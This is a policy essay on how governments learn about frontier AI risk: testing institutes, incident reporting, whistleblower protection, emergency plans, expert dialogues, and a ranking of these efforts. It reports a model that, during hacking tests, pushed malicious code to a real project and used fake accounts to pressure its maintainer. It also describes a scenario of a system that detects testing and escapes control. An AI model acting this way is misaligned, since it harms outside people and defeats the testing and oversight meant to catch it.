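The American centre has been getting weaker. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the centre stopped publishing its research.

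In October the White House planned to bring in three senior officials from the federal AI testing centre, blaming poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Working close to the president's advisers may help testers get a warning heard, but it may also make it harder for them to publish a result that embarrasses the president or a company he favours, as critics quoted by ABC News fear. A bill described in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) would give the centre a basis in law, which would at least make it harder to dissolve.

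The Fable 5 order in June suggests what a government can lose by having a weak centre. Anthropic reported only after the order that weaker models could find the same software flaws. A well-funded public centre could have made that comparison first, and officials might then have chosen a milder response, or decided that Anthropic was wrong.

Government testing has other weaknesses even where a government pays for it properly:

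- Access is voluntary. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute, the first time it had bypassed the testers, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. An institute that needs companies' goodwill may also hesitate to criticise them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.
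- Cheap tests can miss dangers. The institute itself warned in July that smaller computing budgets can understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose that a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of attempts. Testers who can afford 20 attempts have a 67% chance of never seeing it succeed (0.98²⁰). With 200 attempts, that chance falls below 2%.
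- Tests can cause harm. In July the institute discovered that models in its own hacking tests had acted against real people outside them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the person who maintained it to accept the code. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm, and the institute has since tightened its security and monitoring.

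Only a government can give testers access to classified intelligence and direct contact with ministers. Outside groups such as METR can do much of the technical work, and private funders can help train people who later join government.

### Lending experts to government

Governments can also borrow experts. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, American universities and some nonprofits can lend staff to federal agencies for up to four years. Fellowship programmes place scientists in congressional offices, as the American Association for the Advancement of Science has done since 1973. If a senator has to vote on a training threshold, a fellow can explain what it means that same day.

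Programmes that place people in government are probably the easiest measure for a private funder to support, but surprisingly little evidence exists about their effects. They can count placements and the alumni who stay in public service, but those people might have gone into government anyway. A programme with more good finalists than places could choose among them by lottery, then compare those who got a place with those who didn't five years later.

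Who funds expert advisers can undermine trust in their advice. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder mainly concerned about catastrophic AI risks, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said this led Congress to focus on distant dangers at the expense of present ones. Staff on loan from AI companies would have a more obvious conflict of interest. Full disclosure helps, as does having several funders who disagree with each other.

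### Reports from companies and their employees

Developers see their models every day, whereas testers see them for only a few weeks. President Biden's October 2023 order briefly required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests, until President Trump revoked it. California now requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

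Aviation has the longest experience with such reporting. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent NASA confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA removes the names and looks for patterns, and the aviation regulator normally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly. The system has collected more than two million reports, but nobody can separate its effect on safety from that of better aircraft and training.

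Pilots trust NASA with incident reports partly because it cannot fine airlines. A European AI company has to report incidents to the Commission, which can fine it. The possibility of a fine makes the duty to report harder to ignore, but it also gives the company a reason to describe an incident as narrowly as possible.

A duty to report could discourage a company from looking for breaches like the one in Australia's Medicare portal, since it would have to report whatever it found. Lawmakers would need to require monitoring as well as reports, and give the receiving agency enough staff to read them. The agency would also have to keep its files secure, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would be useful to a foreign spy.

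Employees can reveal information that their company does not disclose. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them, while the financial regulator exposed only 7%. In health care, where the law lets whistleblowers keep part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. Protection and a reward seem to encourage employees to reveal information that inspectors miss, though employees can recognise a false invoice more easily than a dangerous level of autonomy in an AI system.

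AI companies have given their staff reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, under the terms of their exit agreements. OpenAI dropped those terms after journalists revealed them. California law now protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess such risks. An engineer on another team could see the same problem and have less protection. Broad protection also carries a risk, since a mistaken or resentful employee could leak trade secrets. A confidential channel to a competent agency would limit that damage.

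### Plans for an emergency

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, asked whether the US government would notice an AI emergency in time and know how to respond. They borrowed their method from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, in which officials prepare for a threat without knowing its date or exact form. They chose three scenarios:

1. Loss of control: a company uses AI to automate much of its AI research, and the resulting system escapes human control.
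2. Theft: a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model and uses it for cyberattacks.
3. Biological weapons: users find a way around the safeguards of a public model and use it to develop such a weapon.

The first scenario starts with AI that makes a company's research two to three times faster. The next generation makes it ten times faster, according to early estimates. Tests suggest the system can tell when it is being tested and may soon be able to hack its way out. The company still puts the system to work because it fears a less careful competitor will do so first. Some employees are alarmed but don't know which official to call. National security officials know this could happen, but they are focused on China and on people who misuse AI.

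Much of the scenario resembled real events by late 2026. METR had measured a large speed-up at Anthropic. The US government had used compulsory powers to restrict foreign access to a model, but did not use them after an AI agent's break-in. The scenario's last step, a system that nobody can stop, is still conjecture.

Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations. Governments have adopted a few of them in part:

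| Proposal in 2024 | Closest equivalent by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular government interviews with developers' staff, and government auditors inside companies | Evaluators and auditors whom the companies invite or hire |
| An emergency unit for AI | Britain has funded one for incidents with rogue agents. In the US, a group of House members plans to assess incidents for Congress |
| International lines for urgent warnings | A US-China incident channel, with no public definition of an incident |
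| Clear responsibilities for each agency | The Super Intelligence Force coordinates US agencies, but has no enforcement powers |
| Plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills | Little that the public can see, apart from exercises by groups such as RAND |

Britain's new National Agentic Security Unit will get £40 million to investigate and respond when AI agents act against instructions, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The same budget includes a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits make the government more dependent on two companies it may have to investigate.

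The Federation of American Scientists suggests a permanent American hub, modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center, to combine intelligence with operational planning. It also wants officials to agree in advance on signposts, such as AI's ability to automate research, so that a plan doesn't depend on anyone's definition of AGI.

A plan can help even if the emergency differs from the one it was made for. Britain's cyber security centre had set deadlines of 2031 and 2035 for replacing encryption that quantum computers might break. In December 2026 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that advances in AI had produced an unexpected discovery about encryption algorithms in current use. He called it "broadly speaking in the set of scenarios that we were contemplating", according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. Officials have an interest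 in sounding prepared, but the centre already had a timetable, and about 70% of British internet traffic already had the new protection.

Leaders seldom read plans, so exercises try to have them work through one. Even a fictional scenario can prompt a leader to act. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager hacks into a military computer, and asked his top general whether it could really happen. The general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

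That example involves only one president, and an exercise can also expose a problem without getting it fixed. In July 2004 officials rehearsed their response to a hurricane that flooded New Orleans, but they had not finished turning the lessons into plans when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. Exercises for leaders are cheap, and a think tank can run one in an afternoon. But the designer chooses the crisis, so a minister who plays one game about a Chinese AI breakthrough may become much too sure that one is imminent.

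### Talks between experts from rival countries

Scientists can sometimes discuss subjects that their governments won't. In track-two dialogues, experts from rival countries meet without formally representing their states. The most famous are the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and brought Western and Soviet scientists together to talk about nuclear weapons.

The strongest case that the Pugwash meetings of scientists influenced governments is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their missile defences. At the meetings in the 1960s, American scientists argued that such defences were dangerous, because a country whose missiles might not get through would build more of them. Many Soviet scientists thought it absurd to object to a defensive weapon, as did the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, when President Johnson's team made the argument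 to him in 1967. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives some of the credit for the later change in the Soviet position to Soviet scientists who had heard the argument from American colleagues and repeated it in Moscow.

Moscow had other reasons to sign. Missile defences were expensive and didn't work well, and the United States had started building a system that the Soviet Union might have struggled to match. American officials were also making the same case directly. Historians can't know what would have happened without Pugwash, so they have to judge its influence from memoirs and from who met whom.

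The nearest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which has brought together leading Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, since October 2023. Participants proposed red lines for AI at the 2024 meeting in Beijing. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University also began discussing military AI in 2019, five years before Biden and Xi agreed that people must control nuclear weapons. The timing is consistent with the idea that such talks help governments reach agreements, but both governments had good reasons of their own to reach this one.

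Universities and foundations can organise these meetings for very little money. But participants can mislead each other if they repeat an official line while seeming to speak for themselves, or if one side mainly wants to learn technical secrets. Chinese scientists may also take personal risks that their American colleagues don't. The most useful result may be that participants already know each other when a government suddenly needs them.

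### The danger of raising the alarm

Telling leaders that AI could decide the balance of power might start the race that the adviser fears. Einstein came to regret his appeal to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Five months after Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essays on superintelligence, a congressional commission proposed a crash programme for AGI. The timing doesn't prove that the essays led to the proposal, but anyone who briefs politicians on AI should worry that their advice could help start a race.

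A warning about AI has two parts: that it may be extremely powerful, and that its builders may be unable to control it. Leaders can easily accept only the first. Suppose a government values a race at:

(1 − r) × V − 200r

where V is the value of winning and r is the chance of losing control. In this invented example, the government starts with V at 20 and r at 2%, so a race is worth 15.6. A briefing that only convinces it of AI's power raises V to 100, and a race is now worth 94. If the briefing also persuades it that r is 40%, a race is worth −20. Half the message makes racing six times as attractive, while the whole message makes it a mistake.

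If policymakers respond more to good news, as Vivalt and Coville found, they are also more likely to absorb the half-message. US policy in 2026 looks consistent with that, since officials feared what foreigners might do with American models more than what the models themselves might do.

The usual reply is that leaders will learn about AI's power anyway. In 2016, a huge Chinese audience watched the AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called this China's "Sputnik moment", and the Chinese government published its national AI plan the next year without needing a briefing from safety researchers. By late 2026, Trump and Xi had both heard about frontier AI from companies, officials and the news, so researchers' silence would now do little to keep leaders unaware of AI's power.

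This reply is convincing that leaders will learn, but less convincing about when and from whom. An adviser who tells them a year earlier may also start the race a year earlier. But if careful advisers say nothing, leaders will mostly hear from companies that want contracts and generals who want budgets, and neither group has much reason to dwell on the second half of the message.

Alarm can also encourage restraint if the danger threatens both sides. In the 1980s, American and Soviet scientists calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could cool the planet and ruin harvests. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that knowing this had been a great stimulus to act. Politicians' memories of their own motives are unreliable, but the finding gave neither country a reason to build more weapons. Evidence about loss of control of AI is likewise most useful when scientists from both rival countries produce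 it and present it, with its uncertainties, in both capitals.

### Ranking the efforts

The ranking puts evidence first and feasibility second. It is a judgment, and the first few places are close.

| Rank | Effort | Evidence | Feasibility | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government testing of models | Fair: companies have repaired flaws that testers found | High in Britain, lower in the US | Useful under every strategy, but access is voluntary |
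| 2 | Briefings that propose one specific step | Good for simple local policies, untested for frontier AI | High | Cheap, but may spread alarm without restraint |
| 3 | Protection for whistleblowers | Fair, from corporate fraud | Medium: needs legislation | Reveals what companies leave out of their reports |
| 4 | Duties to report incidents | Fair, mostly from aviation | Medium: California and the EU have laws | Companies can report only what they notice |
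| 5 | Emergency plans | Limited: a few encouraging cases | High | Costs little, and can help in an emergency nobody foresaw |
| 6 | Exercises for leaders | Weak: anecdotes, and games that reveal gaps | High | Lessons fade unless somebody has to act on them |
| 7 | Placing experts in government | Weak: programmes count placements, not results | High | Probably useful, but funders' motives can discredit it |
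| 8 | Expert dialogues between rivals | Weak: historians can't isolate the effect | Medium: depends on visas and official tolerance | Might matter enormously in rare moments, which nobody can predict |
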